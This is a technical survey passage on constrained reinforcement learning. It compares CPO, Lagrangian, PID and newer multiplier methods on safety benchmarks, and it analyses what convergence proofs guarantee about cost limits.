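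Suppose a policy has two parameters and its cost is exactly at the limit. Raising the first parameter by one unit adds 1 to both reward and cost. Raising the second adds 1 to cost and nothing to reward. If H is the identity matrix, CPO finds ν = 0.5, raises the first parameter and lowers the second by the same amount. Reward increases and the predicted cost stays the same. A primal-dual algorithm with λ = 0.1 at this point would move the parameters in the proportions 0.9 and −0.1. The cost would rise, and the algorithm would correct this only after λ had grown over several updates.

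The threshold therefore enters CPO's policy update directly. In return, Achiam and colleagues can bound the cost of the next policy:

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess can be as large as 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows a discounted cost 140 above the limit, yet a cost of 0 or 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 at this discount. The formula is useful for designing the algorithm, but it says little about how safe a particular robot will be. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact update with approximations and estimates from samples.

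### Which worked better

Ray and colleagues compared the Lagrangian methods with CPO when they released Safety Gym in 2019. Belouadah and colleagues cite that work as evidence that simpler methods, which use only gradients, can match or beat trust-region methods such as CPO. This mattered in practice because CPO's calculations with H make each update require a lot of computation.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced the successor benchmark, reports more mixed results. In the table below, the first number in each cell is reward as a multiple of unconstrained PPO's reward, and the second is normalised cost, which should be at most 1.

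| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | RCPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntGoal1 | 1.00 / 1.81 | 0.26 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.78 | 0.19 / 0.55 |
| PointButton1 | 1.00 / 6.06 | 0.22 / 1.32 | 0.12 / 1.13 | 0.12 / 1.61 |
| PointPush1 | 1.00 / 2.31 | 0.98 / 1.33 | 5.30 / 0.94 | 2.22 / 0.80 |
| DoggoButton1 | 1.00 / 7.57 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1.00 / 36.77 | 0.44 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.23 |

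No algorithm is best on every task. On PointButton1, where a small robot has to press buttons without hitting obstacles, all three exceed the limit. On DoggoButton1, which uses a four-legged robot, all three are safe because they accomplish almost nothing. On PointPush1, RCPO earns five times the reward of the unconstrained agent, which shows that a constraint can even increase reward.

In the more recent tests by Belouadah and colleagues, recalculating the Lagrange multiplier at every step did not make CPO more reliable than PPO-Lagrangian at meeting the cost limit. With a limit of 25 and five training runs per method, CPO's average cost on four navigation tasks was 25.0, 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3, while PPO-Lagrangian's on the same tasks was 24.1, 22.0, 26.8 and 25.8.

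### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the three-speed example from the previous section, an agent that always takes the best response to λ keeps switching between medium and slow. The table shows this for d = 20 and η = 0.001, with λ starting at 0.01.

| Update | λ | Best speed | Reward | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Fast | 10 | 100 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.09 | Medium | 8 | 40 | +0.02 |
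| 3 | 0.11 | Slow | 4 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.09 | Medium | 8 | 40 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.11 | Slow | 4 | 0 | −0.02 |

From the second update onwards, λ alternates between 0.09 and 0.11. The cost meets the limit only on average, so if the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, its safety depends on whether the number of updates was odd or even.

A smaller step size does not stop the switching. With η = 0.0001, λ can settle into a cycle between 0.099 and 0.101, but the agent still switches between costs of 0 and 40. This behaviour is consistent with convergence theorems for the average over training, which the next section covers.

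A neural network changes gradually instead of jumping to the best response, but this causes a delay. λ keeps growing while the policy is unsafe, so it may be far too high by the time the cost has fallen to d. The policy then becomes more cautious than necessary and loses reward, until λ falls and the policy drifts back over the limit. Liu and colleagues suggest that off-policy learning makes this worse, because a reward critic that has learned mainly from unsafe behaviour may give poor estimates once the policy enters the safe region.

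### Adding damping

Engineers have long dealt with similar swings in thermostats and autopilots. The usual remedy is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied it to the multiplier in 2020. In a PID controller for cost, with e_k = J_c − d after update k, the multiplier is

λ = [K_P e_k + K_I (e_1 + … + e_k) + K_D (e_k − e_{k−1})]₊.

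K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The integral term adds up past violations and corresponds to the standard update. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase as soon as the cost comes back down. The derivative term can raise λ while the cost is still within the limit but climbing quickly.

The effect of the proportional term can be worked out for the three-speed example. Let p be the probability of choosing medium over slow, and let the policy change p gradually, with a step size of 0.01. The penalised reward is 4 + p(4 − 40λ), so p rises when λ is below 0.1 and falls when it is above. Near the balance point, the standard update with η = 0.001 makes p swing around 0.5 like a weight on a frictionless spring, with a full cycle about every 50 updates. Adding a proportional term gives

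u″ + 16K_P u′ + 0.016u = 0,

where u = p − 0.5 and the primes denote rates of change per update. The middle term acts as friction. The swings die out for any positive K_P, and a value of about 0.016 is enough to remove them. The policy then settles on the even mix of slow and medium, which meets the limit by itself.

Results on larger tasks vary with the test. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports final costs between 22.7 and 25.6 for PID Lagrangian on four Safety Gym tasks, all close to the usual limit of 25. In the five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in the table above, the PID version of PPO met the limit on four, including PointButton1, where it earned no reward. On AntGoal1, its cost was 1.94 times the limit.

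*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see a three-dimensional game world through a camera, describes the PID version as consistently within the limits. It attributes PPO-Lagrangian's unreliable compliance to constant changes in the multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the archived results for 18 combinations of task and difficulty, and these are less clear-cut. PID's average cost is within the limit in nine combinations and at most 5 per cent above it in the others. PPO-Lagrangian's is within the limit in three.

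*CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark with a cost limit of 25, instead found that PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to meet every limit at the two harder levels. A fixed penalty kept the cost within the limit in 88 per cent of environments at the easiest level and 25 per cent at the hardest.

PID also needs three well-chosen constants. On the PointGoal navigation task, Belouadah and colleagues measured a reward of 6.4 and a cost of 25.1 for PID, compared with 21.8 and 22.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* reports a reward of 26.2 for PID on a Safety Gym task of the same type. The task versions and training settings differ, so PID's two rewards are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that its performance depends heavily on the implementation.

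### Learning rates and cautious cost estimates

Two proposals from 2024 change other parts of the loop. Chen and colleagues make the policy's learning rate depend on λ. The policy update follows the gradient of J_r − λJ_c, whose cost part is ten times as large at λ = 10 as at λ = 1, so a learning rate that suits one multiplier may be much too high for another. Belouadah and colleagues credit the method with scaling the policy's steps to the multiplier, but note that it adds settings to tune.

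The other proposal, by Wu and colleagues, addresses errors in the cost critic of off-policy algorithms. Suppose that d = 25 and the policy's true cost is 30, but the critic predicts 22. The update rule then lowers λ by 3η, although the policy is over the limit. The lower λ makes the policy even less cautious, and the error can persist because no measured cost enters the update. Wu and colleagues deliberately overestimate the cost when the critics are uncertain. This protects against underestimates but can also make the agent avoid safe behaviour. The benefit therefore depends on reducing the uncertainty as training proceeds.

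### Three repairs from 2026

All three of the following methods keep a learned or computed multiplier but make the policy respond to danger sooner.

**Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO).** Belouadah and colleagues add a temporary surcharge to the multiplier whenever the policy is over the limit. During the policy update, the algorithm uses

λ_eff = λ + α w [J_c − d]₊, with w = 1/‖∇J_c‖².

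The factor w accounts for how sensitive cost is to the policy's parameters. If the cost is 10 above the limit, α = 0.3 and the cost gradient has length 2, the surcharge is 0.75. If the gradient has length 20, the surcharge is only 0.0075, because a small parameter change has a large effect on cost. In both cases, if cost changed linearly, a full step along the surcharge's gradient would remove about 30 per cent of the violation. The surcharge is zero when the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

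On nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of d = 25, CSPO's average cost at the end of training was within the limit on all nine, while PPO-Lagrangian's exceeded it on four. CSPO also returned to the limit faster after a violation, taking 3.1 batches on average on PointGoal, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for PID. On the one-legged Hopper, the figures were 2.3, 20.7 and 9.5.

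Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On PointButton, CSPO had 104 violations and PPO-Lagrangian had 83. APPO, an earlier method with a quadratic penalty, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five locomotion tasks. On HalfCheetah, the older algorithm FOCOPS achieved a higher reward than CSPO (2,871 against 2,008) at a higher cost (20.3 against 15.5). Belouadah and colleagues used different values of α for navigation and locomotion, and they acknowledge that the best value depends on the task.

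**Structural Dual Adaptation.** Yu and colleagues start from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is smallest at λ = 0 when the cost is below the limit and at the largest allowed λ when it is above. Ordinary updates avoid this jump only by moving slowly. Structural Dual Adaptation replaces the jump with a smooth response. Between zero and an upper cap, the multiplier satisfies

λ = β(J_c + m(λ) − d),

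where β controls the strength of the response and m(λ) is a weighted average of the episodes' costs. An episode with total reward R and total cost C has a weight proportional to exp((R − λC)/τ), so m reflects what the most successful episodes cost. The default is τ = 1, at which an episode with a penalised return 5 points higher gets about 148 times the weight. A few episodes may therefore determine m. The algorithm finds λ with a simple one-dimensional search after each batch.

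Because J_c and m both count towards the limit, the penalty starts before the cost reaches the limit. If every episode costs the same, λ becomes positive as soon as that cost exceeds d/2. With d = 25 and β = 0.1, λ is 0.5 at a cost of 15 and 2.5 at a cost of 25. To test whether this margin alone makes the method safer, Yu and colleagues compared the full method with a version that has a fixed margin of d/2 and does not adjust for current costs. On the Ant robot, 24.8 per cent of updates were over the limit with the fixed margin and 6.7 per cent with the full method. On Swimmer, the figures were 74.1 and 27.1 per cent, so the margin alone does not explain the improvement.

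A multiplier that reacts quickly can produce a steadier cost. On Ant, the full method changed λ by 0.087 per update on average. PPO-Lagrangian changed it less than a tenth as much and exceeded the limit in 38.7 per cent of updates.

On HASARD, Yu and colleagues set limits of 5 or 50 depending on the task. Their method met the limit in all 18 settings and had the highest reward of any method that did so. Some of these gains are hard to attribute to the multiplier. On the first level of the Armament Burden task, for example, their method earned a reward of 19.5, while unconstrained PPO earned 9.7. A cost penalty can help an agent find better behaviour, as it also did for PPO with a fixed penalty on the second level of that task. But the baseline figures come from archived runs, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

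**Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint (SGPC).** Liu and colleagues focus on what happens after an off-policy agent becomes safe. As λ falls, nothing remains to hold the policy back from the boundary. SGPC adds a second multiplier, μ, that does not fall. For each state in a training batch, the algorithm takes the action a that the policy would choose and tries several small random changes to it. Including the option of no change, it selects the change Δa that minimises

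λ_g‖Δa‖₁ + [Q_c(s, a + Δa) − d]₊,

where ‖Δa‖₁ is the total size of the change and the constant λ_g discourages large ones. If this gives a safer nearby action, training pulls the policy towards it with strength μ, and μ grows. If no change is worthwhile, μ keeps its value and the pull switches off. The pull therefore returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. The agent never uses these altered actions in the environment, so SGPC does not act as a safety filter after deployment.

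With d = 25, the version of SGPC built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm, earned 2,886 on Ant at an average cost of 7.0. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian earned 1,331 at a cost of 22.1, and its cost varied far more between test episodes. The drawback of SGPC's stability is that it sometimes leaves much of the allowed cost unused. On PointButton1, SAC with SGPC earned 29.4 at a cost of 14.4, while SAC with PID earned 33.2 at 22.0. Both met the limit, so PID's higher reward makes it the better solution to the constrained problem there.

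A separate line of work replaces the learned multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts −(1/τ) log(d − J_c) from the reward objective, where τ sets how sharply the barrier rises, and switches to a linear penalty very close to the limit and beyond it. In the three-speed example with d = 20 and τ = 10, the best policy under this penalty is one specific mixture with a cost of 19 and a reward of 5.9. The barrier lowers the reward by 0.1 but removes the tie that made the multiplier oscillate. The paper also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, which loosens its guarantee on the lost reward.

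### The limits that the studies used

CSPO, SGPC and the barrier all use the threshold d inside the policy update, so d affects the policy directly as well as through λ. The experiments still treat d as a setting to choose before training.

| Study | Limits | Tests of several limits on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | 25 per cent torque for robots; failure probability of 0.01 or 0.5 for a simulated Mars rover | Rover only |
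| *HASARD* | 5 or 50, depending on the task | PPO-Lagrangian at the easiest level |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 25 | PointGoal only |
| Yu and colleagues | 25 for robots; 5 or 50 on HASARD | None in the main results |
| Liu and colleagues | 25, 15 and 5 | Four of eight tasks |

In these studies, changing the limit means training again. Liu and colleagues compared seven methods on four tasks at each of the two tighter limits, with five runs per method and task, which took 280 additional training runs.

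Their results also show that a method can meet a cost limit of 25 but exceed a stricter one. On Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 17.1 with a limit of 25, but 32.7 with a limit of 5. TD3-Lagrangian, another off-policy method, had a cost of 390 with a limit of 5, while both versions of SGPC stayed below 1. The ranking was different on PointGoal1, where, with the same limit of 5, TD3 with PID earned 22.8 at a cost of 3.4 and SAC with SGPC earned 18.7 at a cost of 1.8.

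*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets d = 0 for ten earlier methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and CPO, to test whether they can avoid unsafe events almost entirely. With this limit, the standard update can raise λ but never lower it, because costs are never negative and so J_c − d is never negative. A single unlucky batch early in training therefore permanently increases the penalty on cost, even if the policy is perfectly safe from then on.

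## What the convergence proofs guarantee, 2019 to 2026

A designer can learn little from early proofs for primal-dual methods about the policy that a given amount of training will produce. Ding, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2022) that Borkar's proof describes the limit of infinitely many updates, while the proof for RCPO guarantees only a locally optimal policy. Results since 2019 are stronger, but they differ in what they show to converge: the optimal value, an average over training, or the final policy.

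### Zero duality gap without convexity

Duality theory works best for convex problems, in which any point between two permitted points is also permitted. A CMDP is not convex in the action probabilities. Suppose the van from the linear programming example turns into the crowded street with probability p and, once there, drives fast with probability q. Its expected cost is 10pq. If the cost limit d is 5, the policies (p, q) = (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both meet it exactly, but the policy halfway between them, (0.75, 0.75), has an expected cost of 5.625, which is over the limit.

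Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero anyway. Their theorem covers continuous states and actions, and assumes that per-step rewards and costs are bounded and that Slater's condition holds. The policy may assign any probability distribution over actions to each state.

The proof has two steps. First, by a general result in convex analysis, the gap is zero whenever Slater's condition holds and the best reward, V*(d), is a concave function of the threshold, even if the problem itself is not convex. Second, Paternain and colleagues show that V*(d) is concave, using Borkar's 1988 result that the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set. The average of two occupancy measures therefore belongs to a single policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two. For the van, averaging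 the occupancy measures of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) gives the policy (0.75, 2/3), with a cost of exactly 5.

This argument needs one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the designer knows only a range for one transition probability and judges each policy by its worst case within that range. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst-case probability can differ between policies, so rewards and costs are no longer linear in one occupancy measure.

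Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, extended the zero-gap theorem to limits on the probability of entering dangerous areas. They also tested whether a constraint with a larger multiplier reduces the reward more. A simulated agent had to reach a goal past five obstacles, each with its own multiplier, and avoid each with probability 0.999. The multipliers ended between 1.128 and 2.835. Removing the obstacle with the largest multiplier and retraining improved the reward most, and removing the one with the smallest improved it least. When they instead used 1.128 as a fixed penalty for all five obstacles, the agent missed the safety target. A fixed penalty of 2.835 lowered its reward.

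### The gap that a neural network adds

A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues use a number ε to measure how closely it can approximate the others. For every policy π, some setting of the network's parameters must give action probabilities that differ from π's by at most ε in total in each state. Different actions lead to different states, so the errors build up over time, but discounting limits the effect. The two policies' occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1, differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).

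From this, the paper concludes that restricting the policy to a network lowers the optimal dual value by at most

(B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold. The best network policy within the limit obeys a bound of the same form. To see why, take the best unrestricted policy for a slightly stricter limit and let the network imitate it. The stricter limit leaves room for the extra cost of an imperfect imitation. The designer loses about λ_ε for each unit by which the limit is stricter, plus whatever reward the imitation loses.

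Paternain and colleagues describe the loss from using a network as almost zero, which is too optimistic for long tasks. They state the bound for discounted sums, but because of how the occupancy measures are scaled, it holds only for returns multiplied by 1 − γ. For the sums themselves, the factor should be ε/(1 − γ)².

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a fatal mistake, and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, never making the mistake gives a return of 100. If a network cannot reduce the probability of the mistake below 0.5 per cent per step, then ε = 0.01 and its return is about 67, a loss of about 33. Even when the constraint has no effect, the published formula puts the loss at no more than 1. The corrected factor gives a limit of 100, which is true but useless because it equals the maximum return. With a multiplier of 1 and rewards and costs of at most 1, guaranteeing a loss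 of no more than 1 per cent of the maximum return would require ε = 0.00005.

Common networks do not come close to this, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge. For continuous actions, the network typically outputs the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A bell curve over steering angles cannot represent a van that turns left half the time and right half the time, because it puts the most probability on angles in between. Optimal constrained policies may need such a mixture.

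The paper also analyses an algorithm that fully retrains the policy for each new λ. The analysis assumes that the reinforcement learning solver comes within some δ of the best Lagrangian value for every λ. If λ starts at 0, reaching an accuracy e takes at most λ*²/(2ηe) multiplier updates, where η is the step size. λ* can grow in inverse proportion to the Slater margin, so halving the margin may require four times as many updates. Even then, an error remains that depends on η, δ and the network.

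Only the dual value g(λ) converges here, and a good dual value does not imply a good policy. In the three-speed example, g is 6.02 at both λ = 0.099 and λ = 0.101, close to the optimum of 6, but the agent's cost is 40 at one and 0 at the other. In Paternain and colleagues' test, an agent had to cross a river while avoiding an unsafe bridge with probability 0.99. The measured gap effectively vanished with an exact solver. With one policy-gradient step per multiplier update, it shrank more slowly and settled near zero. Merging neighbouring positions into coarser blocks, which limits the available policies, widened the gap, and with the coarsest blocks the agent could not learn the task.

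### A rate for the average over training

Retraining for every λ is expensive, so practical algorithms update the policy and the multiplier in turn. Ding and co-authors proved a rate for this faster loop in 2020 and extended the analysis in the 2022 paper. Their method, natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD), rescales each policy step by how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, much as CPO does with the matrix H. If the policy is a table with one adjustable number for each state and action, the update is

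π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) exp(η₁ [A_r(s, a) − λ_t A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)),

where ∝ means that the probabilities in each state are rescaled to add up to 1. The multiplier follows the usual rule but stays between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ). Here ξ is the Slater margin, the amount by which some policy's cost lies below d.

For rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, and suitable step sizes, the policies after T updates satisfy

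(1/T) Σ_t [V* − J_r(π_t)] ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T),

[(1/T) Σ_t (J_c(π_t) − d)]₊ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T).

The proof treats each state as a repeated choice among actions whose payoffs keep changing. The update multiplies up the probability of high-payoff actions, a rule that online learning theorists had already studied. On average, this rule does almost as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, however the payoffs change. Ding and colleagues sum this guarantee over all states, weighting each state by how often the optimal policy visits it.

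The bound does not depend on the number of states and actions or on where episodes start. The paper's bound for an ordinary policy gradient is weaker. It shrinks only as 1/T^{1/4}, grows with the number of states and actions, and gets worse if the starting distribution rarely covers the states that matter.

The constants in the NPG-PD bound are large. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, guaranteeing an average return within 1 of the optimum takes 4.9 billion updates. When ξ is small, halving it roughly doubles the bound on the violation, so guaranteeing the same limit on violation takes about four times as many updates. These are worst-case figures, and real training may converge far sooner.

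The theorem also assumes that the algorithm knows the current policy's advantages and expected cost exactly, so it does not need to explore. To reach accuracy e, this exact version needs on the order of 1/e² updates, while a version that estimates these quantities from simulated episodes needs on the order of 1/e⁴ episodes. If the policy is a more general function, such as a neural network, the rate holds only up to an error that depends on how well the function fits the problem.

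Both inequalities concern the average over all T policies, and the theorem gives no bound for the last policy alone. For the theorem to cover the deployed system, a designer would have to store every policy from training and draw one at random before each episode.

### Cancellation of errors

An average can hide persistent violations. In the three-speed example with d = 20, an agent that alternates between costs of 40 and 0 has an average violation of zero because each safe episode cancels an unsafe one. A stricter measure counts only the positive parts:

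strong violation = Σ_t [J_c(π_t) − d]₊.

After 1,000 episodes, the alternating agent's strong violation is 500 × 20 = 10,000. Strong regret applies the same rule to reward, so an episode in which an unsafe policy earns more than V* cannot offset one with a poor reward. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, credit Efroni and colleagues (2020) with these measures and illustrate why the measures matter with automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm whatever happens in other episodes.

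According to Zuo and colleagues, Müller and co-authors (2023) achieved strong regret and strong violation that both grow no faster than about √T. Their method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which typically adds a quadratic penalty for violations to the usual linear one. It requires a strictly safe policy to be known in advance, whereas most later methods require only that one exists. Ignoring constants, the √T bound allows about 1,000 units of total violation after a million episodes, and the average violation per episode tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. The bound does not show that the final policy is safe.

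Strong violation still uses the expected cost J_c, so it forbids cancellation between successive policies, but not between different runs of the same policy.

### Convergence of the final policy

Designers usually want last-iterate convergence because they deploy the final policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives two methods with this property. Both update the policy and the multiplier on the same time scale, unlike Borkar's algorithm.

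The paper treats the Lagrangian as a game in which one player chooses the policy to raise it and the other chooses λ to lower it. They seek a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Existing proofs for such games did not apply, partly because the Lagrangian is not concave in the policy and the optimal policy depends on where episodes start. Fixing λ at its optimal value and solving the resulting ordinary problem does not work because of ties like the one between slow and medium, a mistake Ding and colleagues call the scalarisation fallacy.

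**The regularised method (RPG-PD)** changes the game to

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and τ controls the strength of the change. The entropy term favours mixed policies, and the λ² term discourages large multipliers. Together they give the game a single saddle point and damp the swings around it.

They also move the saddle point slightly. If an agent chooses only between slow and medium, with d = 20 and τ = 1, the new saddle point has λ ≈ 0.0998 and a cost of about 20.1. At any saddle point with λ strictly between its lower and upper caps, the cost exceeds the limit by exactly τλ. A smaller τ reduces this excess but weakens the damping.

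The proof tracks a distance, Φ_t, which is the sum of the squared error in λ and the difference between the current policy and the saddle-point policy. Each update multiplies Φ_t by about 1 − ητ and adds a small error, so Φ_t falls quickly to a level proportional to η/τ and stays there. To bring both the reward loss and the violation below e, the step size η must be of order e⁴ and τ of order e². The final policy then meets both targets after about 1/e⁶ updates, up to logarithmic factors. Halving e multiplies the number of updates by at least 64, compared with 4 for the average in NPG-PD.

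The basic proof assumes a finite table and exact values, as NPG-PD does, and keeps every action's probability above a small minimum. With function approximation, the guarantee holds up to an approximation error. λ is capped at 1/((1 − γ)ξ), where ξ is the slack. For given step sizes, the remaining distance grows as 1/ξ², so a problem with little slack needs much smaller steps.

**The optimistic method (OPG-PD)** leaves the game unchanged and makes each player anticipate the other's next move. In the simplest form of this idea, the player uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier, this gives

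λ ← [λ + η(2e_k − e_{k−1})]₊, with e_k = J_c − d.

If we ignore the cut-off at zero, these updates add up to η times the sum of all past violations plus η times the latest one. This is the PID controller from the previous section with K_I = K_P = η and K_D = 0, so the optimistic update has the proportional term that damped the oscillation there.

OPG-PD converges to a saddle point with no bias from regularisation. It does so at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per update. But that factor depends on the CMDP and may be close to 1, so the result does not give a general number of updates like the 1/e⁶ for RPG-PD.

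### Tightening the limit

If a proof bounds the violation by κ, the designer can train with a limit of d − κ and meet d itself. The loss of reward is easy to bound. Suppose a safe policy π̂ has a cost of d − ξ, with ξ larger than κ. Before each episode, use π̂ with probability κ/ξ and the optimal policy for d otherwise. This mixture meets the tighter limit, so

V*(d) − V*(d − κ) ≤ (κ/ξ) (V*(d) − J_r(π̂)).

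In the three-speed example, tightening the limit from 20 to 19 reduces the reward by at most (1/20) × (6 − 4) = 0.1, and the actual loss is exactly 0.1. If the safest policy has a margin of 2 instead of 20, the same tightening may lose half of the reward difference between the optimal policy and the safest one. If the safest policy has no margin, the designer cannot tighten the limit at all.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) use this approach in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*. Their algorithm optimises over occupancy measures, with every constraint tightened by κ. The multipliers at the solution sum to at most 2/φ, where φ is the Slater margin, so a small margin again weakens the bounds. The proof shows that the average of the occupancy measures from training meets the original limits, and a designer can convert that average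 into a single policy by division.

A claim of zero violation may therefore apply only to an average. If the alternating agent trains with a limit of 19, it chooses medium 47.5 per cent of the time and meets the limit of 20 on average, but each policy that chooses medium still has a cost of 40. Several later methods reduce the total violation to a constant by letting the total safety margin offset the total error. Zuo and colleagues object that this leaves the oscillation in place and fails when measured by strong violation.

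RPG-PD can give the stronger kind of zero violation, in which the final policy itself meets the limit. Ding and colleagues show that suitably tightening the constraint achieves this with a reward within e of the optimum.

### FlexDOME's shrinking margins

RPG-PD's guarantee assumes exact knowledge of each policy's returns and does not bound violations during training. Zuo and colleagues address both problems with FlexDOME, which learns an unknown CMDP by acting in it for T episodes of H steps each. It combines the entropy and λ² terms with a safety margin m_t that shrinks roughly as t^{−1/6}, so the limit in episode t is d − m_t. To encourage exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus to its estimates for rarely visited state-action pairs.

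The central inequality bounds the violation in a single episode by

[H^{3/2} √(2Φ_t) + (4H/ξ) τ_t − m_t]₊,

where Φ_t is again the distance to the regularised saddle point. The first term covers learning errors, and the second covers the bias from regularisation. If m_t exceeds their sum, the policy is safe in that episode. The margin must therefore shrink no faster than the errors do, and the slowest error, which comes from estimating the unknown CMDP, shrinks as t^{−1/6} up to logarithms. This slow rate limits the reward, because the margin can cost up to (H/ξ) m_t in each episode.

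Summed over the episodes, the strong violation grows at most logarithmically in T, and the strong regret is of order T^{5/6}. The table shows the powers of T for a million episodes, without constants and logarithms. The bounds for earlier methods are as reported by Zuo and colleagues.

| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Final policy converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and co-authors (2023) | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
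| Müller and co-authors (2024) | 380,000 | 380,000 | Yes |
| Kitamura and co-authors (2024) | 139,000 | 139,000 | Yes |
| FlexDOME (2026) | 100,000 | 1 | Yes |

The 1 in the last row omits a large constant. The proof allows a violation of up to H in every early episode, until the margin falls below half the Slater margin. The length of this phase grows as the ninth power of H, before counting other factors. For H = 5, that power alone is about two million episodes. Each further halving of the margin takes 64 times as many episodes.

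A separate theorem guarantees that, with suitable constant settings, the final policy's reward is within order e of the optimum and its expected cost is within the limit after about 1/e⁴ episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random CMDPs with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, using five runs. Its violation stayed near zero, while an ordinary primal-dual method and Kitamura and co-authors' method oscillated and kept accumulating violations. Removing the regularisation brought the oscillations back. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than Kitamura and co-authors' method. But the experiments multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because the full margin was too conservative, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover such small margins. The results therefore support the design of the algorithm more than the theorem.

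### Where the assumptions fail in deep reinforcement learning

| Method | What converges | Knowledge and exploration | Policies covered | Effect of a small Slater margin ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining, 2019 | Dual value | Near-perfect solver for every λ | Networks that can approximate any policy | Updates can grow as 1/ξ² |
| NPG-PD | Average over training | Exact values, or estimates from sampled episodes | Tables; other functions up to an error | Violation bound grows as 1/ξ |
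| RPG-PD | Final policy | Exact values in the basic result | Tables; other functions up to an error | Remaining distance grows as 1/ξ² |
| OPG-PD | Final policy | Exact values | Tables | Within a problem-dependent rate |
| FlexDOME | Final policy; strong violation also bounded | Unknown model; exploration bonuses from visit counts | Tables | Cap on λ and reward loss per unit of margin grow as 1/ξ |

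Most of these assumptions fail for a simulated robot. Practical algorithms can only estimate J_c, from a small batch of episodes or from a critic. FlexDOME's exploration bonus depends on how often the agent has visited each state, but a robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state. Extensions to general functions replace the table with an error term that is hard to measure for a large network. The assumption of a near-perfect solver is also doubtful, as RCPO's poor result on the walking robot suggests.

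The algorithms also need the Slater margin to set the cap on λ. A designer can estimate the margin by first training an agent that only minimises cost, but this takes another training run and may not find the safest policy. When costs are never negative and d = 0, as in the SB-TRPO experiments, no policy has any margin, so none of the theorems in the table apply.

In all these theorems, d stays constant during training. The zero-gap proof compares different thresholds, but only to establish the shape of V*(d), and each threshold has its own optimal policies. FlexDOME tightens the limit temporarily and can estimate d from noisy observations, but it still converges to a policy for one underlying value of d. If a user changes d after training, the saddle point generally moves, and the theorems do not bound how far the old policy may violate the new limit.

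## Offline versions trained for one threshold, 2019 to 2022

Offline learners avoid the risks of trial and error by training on a log of past decisions. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, note that large logs already exist for driving and power grid control. A designer can also add a constraint after collecting the data. If the log records braking, for example, the designer can assign a cost to every braking step and train a smoother policy from the same records, even if every policy that produced them broke the new limit.

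### How a wrong cost estimate moves the limit

The cost critic's training target for a logged step, c + γ Q_c(s′, a′), depends on the action a′ that the new policy would take in the next state s′. If the log has no example of a′ in that state, the value of Q_c(s′, a′) must be extrapolated, and any error in it enters the target for the logged action. One bad estimate can therefore distort many other predictions.

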